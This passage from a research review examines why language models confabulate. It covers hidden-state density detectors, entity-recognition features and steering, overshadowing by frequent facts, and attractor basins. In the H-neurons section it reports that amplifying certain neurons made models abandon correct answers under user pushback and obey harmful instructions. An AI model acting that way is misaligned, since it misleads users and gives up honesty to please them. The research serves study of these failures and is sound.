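The improvements don't show that moving to a denser region makes a model more truthful. The starting score is 0.50 because the researchers chose 150 right and 150 wrong answers. If the wrong answers came from different questions than the right ones, any method that lets the model answer again will fix many of them. When the new method intervened at every token, the model answered 49% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. If a perfect detector flagged only the wrong answers and the model redid those with that accuracy, the score would be $0.5+0.5\times0.49\approx0.75$.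 The reported score with PCNET was 0.72, so by this rough calculation, the gain could come entirely from knowing which answers to replace. A useful control would let the model answer the flagged questions again without any penalty for low density, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Near a boundary is not the same as far from other states

Liu and colleagues also adapted methods for finding unusual inputs, but their most successful detector measures something other than isolation. It calculates how far the final hidden state is from the boundaries where another token would overtake the top-scoring one. For a hidden state $z$, top token $\hat c$ and rival $c$, the distance is at least

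$$D(z,c)=\frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)\cdot z+(b_{\hat c}-b_c)}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

The detector averages this over the rivals, divides by the state's distance from a central point, and averages the result over all tokens in the answer. A low value means the model could easily have picked other tokens.

In the toy example, the state (1, 2) gives "dog", "cat" and "chair" scores of 3, 2 and 0. The state is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ from the boundary with "cat" and $3/\sqrt5\approx1.34$ from the boundary with "chair", for an average of 1.02. With the origin as the central point, we divide this average by the state's distance from the origin, $\sqrt5$, and get 0.46.

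For the state (1, 1), where "dog" and "cat" tie, the same calculation gives 0.16, so this state looks more suspicious. But it may well be in a crowded region, because many sentences about pets could continue with either word. The state (−10, 10) gives 0.97, which looks very safe, since "dog" beats "cat" by 20 points. It would get that value even if no text had ever produced a state near it. A state's distance from the nearest boundary therefore doesn't show how isolated it is.

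The main test used Llama 3.2 3B on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. One question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the answer is a bank. These were the AUROCs:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Boundary distance, 1,000 most likely rivals | 0.692 |
| Boundary distance, all rivals | 0.682 |
| Direction of the state as seen from the origin | 0.661 |
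| Perplexity (average improbability of the tokens) | 0.632 |
| Direction of the state as seen from the average training state | 0.628 |

The two direction scores measure how closely a state points towards the readout vector of its top token. The score that uses the average state from CSQA's training questions is the most closely related to where ordinary states lie, and it did slightly worse than perplexity.

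Boundary distance reached 0.686 even when calculated using only the runner-up token. Most of its success therefore comes from the gap between the top two tokens, which also largely determines softmax confidence. The detector uses the geometry of hidden states mainly to measure the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Boundary distance worked in other models too. With Qwen3 32B, it beat perplexity by 0.657 to 0.584 on CSQA and by 0.806 to 0.769 on GSM8K. It remained effective when the model sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Most of these tests involve reasoning, though, and a model that picks "library" for the revolving door probably doesn't lack a fact about revolving doors. Missing facts matter most on datasets like TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink there.

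### Length, layer and unfamiliar tasks

Some detectors may succeed because of properties that have little to do with truth, such as response length. When Agnimo and colleagues sorted Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth responses into five groups by length, 27% of the shortest group and 85% of the longest contained a hallucination. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty estimators for that model. Within each group, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, little better than chance.

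Longer responses have more opportunities for error, so any score that rises with length can appear to detect hallucinations. Token-level distance could be affected if states late in a response tend to be further from the reference set than early ones. In this experiment, length didn't fully explain the results for Mistral 7B, where answer probability still had an AUROC of at least 0.64 within each length group. For both Llama models, the AUROC fell to around chance or below.

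The result can also depend on the layer. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments, token-level distance usually worked best in the middle layers, but for Gemma the last layer was best on MMLU and the chat summaries. Distance based on the average state of the whole answer usually worked better in the last layer than in the middle ones. It is hard to treat a sparse region as a general cause of fabrication if it is visible only at some layers and only with some ways of averaging.

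To test their detectors on new kinds of questions, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained them on all the datasets except one and tested them on the one left out. For the regression that combines relative distance with answer probability, the PRR on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122. Answer probability alone scored 0.277, so adding distance made the detector worse. On MMLU, the same regression fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still well above the 0.405 of answer probability alone.

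A different way of combining the two scores worked better. It had the best average rank in this test and reached 0.770 on MMLU, although its training data contained only summaries and questions with free-form answers. Distances can therefore be useful on unfamiliar tasks, but how useful depends on the task and on how the detector uses them. SAPLMA, a small neural network that predicts truthfulness directly from hidden states, did much worse, with a PRR of only 0.009 on TruthfulQA after training on other datasets.

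If the reference set contains only summaries, a distance measure may make every exam question look isolated, including the ones the model can answer easily.

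## Does the model register that it does not know?

Distance detectors flag answers as likely false when the hidden states are unusual, with limited success. A rival explanation of confabulation, the *failed-check account*, doesn't require the states to be unusual. On this account, a model computes something like a check on whether it can recall facts about the subject of a question, and a chatbot trained to abstain does so when the check comes out negative. Confabulation happens when the check gives the wrong result, or when the result has too little influence on the answer.

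The account is mainly about the third link of the sparse-region explanation, that the model answers instead of saying it doesn't know. To support the account, researchers have to find information in the hidden states about whether the model can answer, and then show that the model uses that information, which is much harder.

### Questions that a passage can't answer

Some early evidence came from reading comprehension. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. The models often made up an answer when given an ordinary prompt, but they did far better when told that some questions might be unanswerable.

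The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model identifies with the share of its abstentions that are justified. On one dataset, the hint raised the F1 of Flan-UL2 from 46.3 to 92.3 out of 100. On a set of Google searches, it raised the F1 of Flan-T5 from 5.7 to 85.6. The hint also made the models' answers to answerable questions about 8% worse on average.

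Slobodkin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the answer, using 800 examples. They report that it could separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and that a classifier trained on one dataset also worked on others. The hidden state contained this information even when the model went on to invent an answer.

They point out that a hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes, so an accurate classifier doesn't establish that the model runs a check. Their questions also test whether a passage given to the model contains the answer, whereas confabulation in the causal sense depends on whether the fact is in the model's weights.

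### Features for known and unknown subjects

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of facts stored in a model's weights. The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) to complete facts about them, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

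"Unknown" therefore describes what the model could recall. The researchers didn't count how often each subject appeared in the training text. They acknowledge that some labels are wrong, since a model can correctly guess a fact about a subject it doesn't know.

They then used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on unknown subjects than on known ones:

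$$s^{\text{unknown}}=f^{\text{unknown}}-f^{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 15% of known ones scores 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives a score for features that indicate known subjects.

A feature could score well by responding only to obscure basketball players. To find a more general one, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of subject and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scores 0.5 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.8 on three and 0.1 on the fourth. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens in ordinary text.

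The features that best separated known from unknown subjects were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Because "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" consist of ordinary words, the second feature doesn't just detect strange spellings. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-subject features were active more often and the known-subject features less often, as we would expect.

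### Steering a model into declining or inventing

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models, which were not trained as chatbots, and then tested whether the features affected the chat versions. They asked 100 questions about unknown subjects and counted how often the model declined to answer because it lacked the information.

Without intervention, the smaller chat model declined some of the questions. Steering it with the unknown-subject feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types. Steering with the known-subject feature lowered it only slightly. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

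The model normally answered Akron, Ohio when asked where LeBron James was born, but with the unknown-subject feature turned up, it replied that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. It normally declined to answer when asked when Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born, but gave the date as 1 August 1994 with the known-subject feature turned up.

The near-100% rate comes from questions about unknown subjects, where declining is the right response, and not from questions about known subjects such as LeBron James. In this test, it was much easier to make the model decline than to make it invent an answer. The known-subject feature had only a small effect, which matters because the failed-check account depends on a false sense of familiarity causing confabulation.

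The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two are at right angles, the resulting state is about 2.24 times as long as the original, and its cosine similarity to the original is only about 0.45. Such a state is probably unlike any that a prompt produces.

The responses didn't change steadily as steering strength increased. One question asked where Leo Barnhorst, a player the model didn't know, was born. Without steering, the model said Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400, it declined to answer or said it couldn't find him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player. The main test used strengths of 400 to 550.

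Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the direction normally causes it. In a removal test, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could write anything in the unknown-subject direction, and the model then declined to answer far less often. This is better evidence that the chat model ordinarily relies on the direction when it abstains, because the test does not use an oversized vector. However, the change may have disrupted something else that abstaining depends on.

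### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The features also seem to affect recall. In the usual account, attention at the last position extracts the answer from the subject's hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues identified two attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) that do this in the smaller Gemma model. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promoted the names of two of his teams, "Clippers" and "Raptors".

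These heads attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-subject feature reduced this attention, even when the subject was known, and steering with the known-subject feature increased it.

The researchers compared each feature with ten random ones, using 100 prompts, to check that the effect didn't come from simply adding a vector. The known-subject feature increased attention significantly more than the random features in 10 of 10 comparisons for both Gemma models and 7 of 10 for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-subject feature reduced it in 9 of 10 comparisons for the smaller Gemma and 10 of 10 for Llama, but only 1 of 10 for the larger Gemma. The larger Gemma's second-best unknown-subject feature reduced it in 9 of 10.

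This suggests how a negative check could contribute to confabulation. If the last position takes in less information about the subject and the model still answers, the answer has to depend more on the rest of the question. That would produce the kind of default described earlier, such as "Dublin" for an Irish politician. The link to confabulation is a guess, because the experiment measured attention and not the invented answers.

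### A default of declining

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same tracing method as for the Dallas question. Their example was an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the model in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of him.

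In the trace of the apology, features for sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Those features got their input from features active in almost any conversation between a user and the chatbot. Declining therefore seems to be the default, and something has to switch it off before the model can answer.

In the Michael Jordan example, features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". Another group of features, for unfamiliar names, also promoted declining to answer. A generic first-name feature helped activate this group, so it too may be on by default whenever a name appears.

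To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Turning up the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, which didn't fit the other results. The interventions that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

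### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A check for familiar names can go wrong because recognising a person is different from knowing a particular fact about them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher on their own team, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

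Some of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan example were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the features that promote declining. When the researchers turned the known-answer and known-entity features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper. The known-answer features they had identified were inactive for Batson, and turning them on made the model invent a paper for him too.

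This is the clearest case of a failed check causing a natural confabulation. It also fits poorly with the sparse-region explanation, since the model invented a paper for the more familiar person and abstained for the less familiar one. But the example covers only one pair of names, and the researchers didn't measure whether the hidden states for either question were isolated. The request for a paper by Karpathy could be in a sparse region even though his name is familiar.

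The known-entity features aren't enough, because a model also needs to register when it lacks a fact about a famous person. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They examined the hidden state just before the answer begins in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, using only questions that the model answered. The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732.

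In ordinary text, that feature activates on phrases about missing information, such as a shooting "for reasons unknown" or a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The model may use one representation both for facts missing from a text and for facts the model can't recall. However, some of the wrong answers were about unknown subjects, so the feature could partly be another detector of unfamiliar names.

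### A direction for confabulation

Ardoin and colleagues looked for a single direction that distinguishes recalling facts from inventing them. They wrote questions in eight categories: English words, French words, celebrities, airports, proteins, medicine, law and culture. Each category included questions about real things, such as insulin, and about invented ones, such as the English word "Brindish".

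The researchers recorded Llama 3 8B's hidden states at layer 14, at the last position before the answer. They reduced these states to two dimensions, using a method that keeps only some of the coordinates, and trained a classifier to separate the two groups of questions. They tested whether a classifier trained on one category worked on the others.

Classifiers trained on a single category usually worked on the others too. One trained on celebrities was right for 95.8% of the questions in the other seven categories. The figure was 74.3% for one trained on airports, but only 51.2% for one trained on medicine, about the same as guessing. A classifier trained on all the other categories got 92.5% of the medical questions right, so those questions weren't hard to classify in themselves. The researchers think the medical training questions varied more in ways unrelated to whether the subject was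 real.

These percentages measure how well the classifier separates real subjects from invented ones, not how well it predicts confabulation. In a control experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on questions that anyone can answer without knowing who the subject is, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is. This classifier did little better than chance on the original questions. They conclude that the direction reflects how the model responds to a request for facts, rather than just whether it recognises the name.

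For the steering test, Ardoin and colleagues calculated the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups of celebrity questions. They then added this difference, at various strengths, to the hidden states for questions in the other categories. Another language model judged whether each answer contained invented information, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 95% of the time.

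Steering away from confabulation reduced the share of invented answers, and at moderate strengths the model could still recall facts about real subjects. One question was about the early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder, which doesn't exist. The unmodified model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. After steering, it replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Steering toward confabulation produced a different list of invented symptoms.

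The method is fragile. At extreme strengths, the model also failed to recall facts about real subjects, and some of its output became incoherent. Strong steering towards confabulation eventually made invented answers less common, possibly because it added too much noise. A vector with fewer nonzero coordinates achieved the same effect with less incoherence, but the researchers say the method needs much more testing before anyone can rely on it to reduce hallucination.

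### Neurons linked to hallucination and compliance

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked at single neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever abstaining. They then measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is":

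$$\text{contribution}_j=\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's total output and $h^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron $j$. If $h^{(j)}$ has length 0.5 and $h$ has length 10, the neuron's contribution is 0.05.

A classifier predicted hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the *H-neurons*. They made up less than 0.1% of neurons in each of the six models, and far less in most. The table compares the classifier's accuracy on new questions with that of a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test sets contained equal numbers of true and hallucinated answers, so guessing would score 50%.

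| Model | TriviaQA: H-neurons | TriviaQA: random | Invented subjects: H-neurons | Invented subjects: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

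The H-neurons did clearly better than random neurons in every model on TriviaQA. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on invented subjects, with accuracy below chance. Random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B, so the signal there is spread well beyond the H-neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a right answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. This *over-compliance*, as the researchers call it, suggests that some confabulation comes from a general tendency to give users what they ask for, which could override a working check. The effect was uneven. The researchers also say that suppressing the neurons isn't enough on its own to control hallucination without making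 the model less useful.

The same neurons also predicted hallucination in the base models, and chatbot training changed their weights relatively little. The tendency therefore seems to begin in pretraining.

### A signal is not self-knowledge

A model can contain a usable signal about what it knows and still report its knowledge inaccurately. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given subject, it favoured "Yes" over "No" even for unknown subjects. Steering with the entity features shifted this preference, but only slightly in some cases. They caution that recognising entities doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts.

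The word "check" can also overstate what the model does. A feature that is active on familiar names, and that training has connected to answering, would be enough to explain the results of these experiments. The model would not need to inspect its memory and decide whether it knows the answer.

### Is the unknown an empty region?

The failed-check account and the sparse-region explanation rest on different assumptions about unfamiliar names. Each unfamiliar name is rare, but a model processes such names often during training, because news reports, court records and team lists are full of people whom the training text mentions once. The hidden states for these names could therefore form a crowded region, and the model could have learned a response to names that it can't recall anything about.

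The sparse autoencoders offer some indirect support. They were trained on ordinary text, and an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a feature for a pattern that almost never occurs. The unknown-subject features therefore suggest that the pattern is fairly common. But a hidden state has many other components, so it can contain a common feature and still be far from its nearest neighbours.

The two accounts could also be combined, if the check responds to distance from familiar subjects. As a toy example, suppose three familiar people have hidden states at 0, 10 and 20 on a line, and the known-entity features activate for any state within 2 units of one of them. An unfamiliar name at 5 doesn't activate the features, so the chatbot declines to answer by default. An unfamiliar name at 1 is close enough to 0 to activate them, which switches off the default, and the chatbot invents an answer.

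In this version, a chatbot confabulates *near* familiar subjects and is more likely to abstain farther from them, which is the reverse of what the sparse-region explanation predicts. A base model has much less training to decline, so it might invent an answer at either position, as Haiku did with "Pickleball". The position at 5 could also be crowded with other unfamiliar names, since a hidden state can be far from familiar subjects without being in a sparse region.

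### An experiment to separate the accounts

None of the experiments above measured representation density alongside the entity features. A test could start with several thousand questions of the same form and length about obscure real people, using only facts the model can't recall. The researchers would choose a layer and a reference set of ordinary text in advance. For each question, they would record the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference state, the distance to the nearest familiar subject, how active the known-subject and unknown-subject features were, and whether the model abstained or invented an answer.

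The important comparison is between questions that produce the same feature activity but fall in regions of different density. If the model invents more answers in the sparser regions, density has an effect that the check doesn't explain. If density makes no difference in that comparison, but feature activity still predicts invention at equal density, the results favor the failed-check account. If distance from familiar subjects predicts the feature activity and has no further effect on the answers, the combined account fits best.

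An intervention would then have to change either feature activity or density while holding the other fixed. Large steering vectors are unsuitable because they change the features and also push the hidden state far from ordinary ones. The researchers could instead transplant hidden states between names in real prompts. They would replace the state for one obscure name with the state for another that has the same feature activity but lies in a denser region. Other swaps would change the feature activity while keeping the density the same. A transplanted state can clash with the rest of its new prompt, so they would also need control swaps between names whose states match in both feature activity and density.

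## Do confident errors also arise in well-populated regions?

If sparse regions make models confabulate, a model should confabulate less on questions close to something it saw often in training than on questions far from everything it saw. Several groups of researchers have found errors in which the model seems to answer a question about a rare subject as if it were about a similar, more common one. The researchers didn't measure representation density, so their results don't directly show that these errors occur in crowded regions. But the results do suggest a cause of confident errors that doesn't require a sparse region.

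### When a common fact hides a rarer one

A question usually combines several conditions, and a model can answer as if one of them were missing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*. They found it even in models trained only on true statements and attribute it partly to imbalance in the training data.

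In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, a politician. To measure overshadowing, they trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on artificial text.

In a simplified version of their set-up, the training text contains $m$ statements like "Happy New Year" and $n$ rarer ones like "Happy Groundhog Day". Both start with "Happy", and the second word determines the ending. If the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", the common statement has overshadowed the rare one.

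The measure, $R$, is how often the model gives the common ending to rare prompts, divided by how often it gives that ending to the common prompts, where it is correct. If the model completes 90% of the common prompts correctly and gives the common ending to 45% of the rare ones, $R$ is 0.5. The researchers found that

$$R=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad P=\frac{m}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Multiplying the ratio $P$ by a given factor therefore always raises $R$ by the same amount. If going from 2:1 to 10:1 raised $R$ by 0.2, going from 10:1 to 50:1 would raise it by another 0.2. The researchers tested ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The law must break down eventually, because the logarithm has no upper limit and a model can't give the wrong ending more than 100% of the time.

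$R$ also rose with the logarithm of how much of the prompt the two kinds of statement share, and with the logarithm of model size. By Zhang and colleagues' count, "singer" is one of seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", so the rest of the prompt can easily outweigh it. They suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and lose some of the distinctions between rare facts and common ones.

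Because the law depends on a ratio, it implies, taken literally, that a fact mentioned 100 times is as vulnerable beside a rival mentioned 1,000 times as a fact mentioned once is beside a rival mentioned ten times. Under theories based only on how often a fact appears, the second fact would be at much greater risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that competition between pieces of knowledge, as well as data sparsity, causes hallucination.

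In their theory of shortcuts, Hu and colleagues also propose that common associations displace less common ones, but they couldn't observe the training frequencies. Zhang and colleagues set the frequencies themselves, so their evidence is stronger. However, they built their statements from randomly chosen tokens, while real text about a rare subject usually contains many clues that distinguish the subject from others. They also examined OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge in that model too.

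Whether these errors are confabulations in the causal sense depends on whether the model had learned the rarer fact. $R$ doesn't distinguish between a fact that the model learned but failed to use and one that it never learned. The researchers' remedy provides some evidence. It masks words in the prompt to find which ones the model underweights, then reduces the dominant pattern's influence on the next token. This improved accuracy by 13.1 to 27.9% on three datasets without further training, so the information behind the corrected answers must already have been in the model's weights or in the prompt.

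### From Elon Ganor to Elon Musk

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe a similar error about an obscure person. Their prompt was about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor".

To trace such errors, Bhatia and colleagues apply the logit lens to the hidden state at the answer position in each layer and keep the highest-scoring concepts. They then replace words in the prompt to see which concepts depend on which words. In the Ganor example, concepts associated with Musk dominated by the last layer. They think that descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" activate associations that training has strongly reinforced, which pull the hidden state towards the more famous person.

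They measure this drift with a *contextual alignment score*. Let $C$ be the concepts that fit the context, $D$ the concepts that fit the competing interpretation, and $a(v)$ the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the readout vector of concept $v$. The score is

$$\text{CAS}=\frac{\sum_{v\in C}|a(v)|}{\sum_{v\in C\cup D}|a(v)|}$$

Suppose a prompt mentions a bank beside a river. If the similarities are 0.3 for "river", 0.1 for "water" and 0.4 for "money", the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In one such example, Qwen3 0.6B wrongly answered as if the bank were a financial institution. Its top concepts were mostly about rivers at layer 15 but mostly about money at layers 23 and 27.

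The researchers tested four models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters on 750 examples each. The last layer's score had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate, so it accounted for about 75% of the variation.

The correlation provides little evidence about obscure people, because it comes from ambiguous prompts like the one about the bank. Ganor is only one example. The score at the last layer also partly duplicates the answer, since the readout uses much the same similarities to choose the next token. A strong correlation several layers earlier would be more informative. It is also unclear whether each data point is one answer or an average over several, and averaging tends to make correlations look stronger.

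Here, being near Musk means that the hidden state points towards the readout vectors of words associated with Musk. Bhatia and colleagues didn't check how many other hidden states were nearby, so the state could have been in a crowded region or an empty one.

### Right answers that lose

If a common wrong answer can displace the right one, the model might still contain some trace of the right one. Ruscio and Thompson looked for such traces in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions from PopQA. The models answered 14 to 28% of the questions correctly, and PopQA includes many rare facts, so the models had probably never learned some of the answers.

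The researchers trained a probe, a small network that scores possible answers using a hidden state from the middle or later layers. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher than a set of decoys. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys would be other birthplaces.

The probe found the right token in 27.2 to 30.8% of the failures, depending on the model. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as correct, did so in 10.0 to 14.9%. So the hidden states contain some information about answers that the models failed to give, but the probe missed the right answer in about 70% of failures.

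The researchers then edited the final hidden state $h$ to give the right answer more support:

$$h'=h+(T-u\cdot h)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of the right token's readout vector, and $T$ is the median support for the right token on questions that the model answered correctly. Suppose the right answer is "Leeds", with support of 5, but the model picks "Cork", with support of 7. If $T$ is 8, the edit raises the support for "Leeds" from 5 to 8.

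The edit made the right token the top prediction in 83.0 to 92.2% of failures, while an equally large change in a random direction did so in at most 0.6%. But only 30.5 to 38.0% of the full answers were correct. One reason is that different answers can start with the same token. A model that correctly begins with "San" can still continue with "Diego" when the answer is "San Francisco".

Researchers need to know the right answer to make this edit, so it can't correct errors in ordinary use. A successful edit also doesn't show that the model had stored the answer, because enough extra support would make almost any token the most likely output.

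### Is the rival too strong or the right answer too weak?

In the simplest version of overshadowing, the common answer wins because it has unusually strong support. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by setting the support for the winning wrong token to its usual level in successful answers. This produced the right token in only 2.6 to 7.6% of failures. In most failures, the right token had too little support to win even against a wrong token with ordinary support. The test is limited because weakening one wrong token may only allow another to win.

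Ruscio and Thompson also found a different effect of model size than Zhang and colleagues did. The rival was too strong for the edit to overcome in 50.7% of failures in the smallest of five Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters), but in only 14.3% of failures in the largest (14 billion). The two experiments measure different things, but Ruscio and Thompson's results don't suggest that strong rivals are a bigger problem in larger models.

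Competition may matter more when the model has some information about the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson compared failures in which the logit lens could read the right token with other failures in which the wrong token had won by a similar margin. In the Qwen3 models, the wrong token was too strong for the edit to overcome about 1.2 to 2.5 times as often when the right token was readable. This result fits overshadowing better than the results for all failures do.

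They also looked for a general preference for common tokens. They averaged the final hidden states from all 500 questions, which removes most of the information about each question, and applied the readout to the average. In 67 to 82% of failures, this already gave the model's wrong token a higher score than the right one. The size of the preference correlated with how common the tokens were, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.57.

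Part of this apparent drift towards frequent answers is a selection effect. The wrong tokens in the comparison are the ones that scored highest, so we would expect the average state to favour them. Removing the direction associated with frequency recovered only about 1% of failures in the Qwen3 models, no better than removing a random direction. The models do favour common tokens, but the frequency direction doesn't seem to be what prevents them from giving the right answer.

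### Facts that a model can state in another format

A model sometimes gets a fact wrong in one prompt format but states it correctly in a slightly different one. Ruscio and Thompson presented each question in up to four formats, for example with "Q:" and "A:" labels or with "The answer is" at the end. Among the 500 questions, they found 18 to 45 cases per model in which one format produced the right first token and another didn't.

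They then reran the failing prompt, replacing the late MLP outputs at the last position with those from the successful prompt. The model produced the right token in 50 to 90% of these cases, compared with less than 10% when the MLP outputs came from a different question.

The subject is equally rare in both formats, so data sparsity alone can't explain why the model succeeds with one and fails with the other. The sparse-region explanation could still hold if the failing format led to a less familiar region, but the researchers didn't measure density. Some successes may also be lucky guesses, since a model choosing between a few likely countries will sometimes pick the right one.

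### The claim about high-dimensional regions

*The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (March 2026), an earlier version of Ruscio and Thompson's paper, reported that uncertain inputs occupy regions with two to three times the intrinsic dimension of those of factual inputs. This seemed to support the idea of special regions for unknown answers.

The figures for language models in its main comparison are smaller than that. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated dimension was 11.8 for factual questions, 15.1 for questions likely to cause hallucination and 18.1 for impossible ones. Across the three models compared, the ratios range from about 1.3 to 1.6. The paper's example from an image generator does show a ratio of 2.5. Even if the claim were right, intrinsic dimension doesn't measure sparsity.

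The current version no longer makes this claim. Its Appendix A lists corrections to a version submitted for review. One fixes a serious error in the code, which normalised the final hidden state twice before applying the readout. With this error, the calculated top token matched the model's real one in only 16 to 88% of cases, compared with 96 to 100% after the correction.

In the submitted version, before the correction, raising support for the right answer almost never helped Qwen2.5 3B, but in the current version it helps in 90.7% of that model's failures. Ruscio and Thompson note that they also changed the prompts and the set of questions, so the extra normalisation may not be the only reason for the change.

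Appendix A doesn't mention intrinsic dimension. The error affected calculations based on the final hidden state, but the March version also reported higher dimensions in middle layers, so the error doesn't explain why the claim disappeared. The current paper neither supports nor refutes the claim.

### Basins and dense regions

Other researchers describe recall and hallucination in terms of *attractor basins*. An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. If rain that falls anywhere in a valley drains into the same lake, the whole valley is the lake's basin.

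A basin is different from a dense region. Suppose a model has attractors at 0 and 10 on a line, and each step moves a state halfway towards the nearer one. A state at 4 moves to 2, then 1, then 0.5. It starts in the basin of 0 even if no text has ever produced another state near 4. After a few steps, it is close to the other states that have moved towards 0, so a state can start in a sparse region and end in a dense one. A dense region also doesn't have to be a basin. If the model left every state where it was, thousands of states could lie close together near 7 without attracting any others.

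In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) propose that each learned fact forms a basin, and they distinguish two ways an answer can go wrong. In a *conflict*, information in the prompt contradicts a fact in the model's weights and keeps the hidden state from settling in the right basin. In what they call *hallucination*, the model never learned the fact, so the hidden state has no basin to settle in and drifts. The readout can produce a confident answer in both cases.

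The researchers tested this on an artificial task that paired identifiers with unique codes. They taught the model the pairs using LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. They then measured the distance from each hidden state to the nearest memorised basin. This distance separated correct recall from hallucination much better than output entropy did. A detector based on distance rejected no correct answers, whereas one based on entropy would have had to reject most of them. Distance also separated the two when a model without adapters answered ordinary factual questions.

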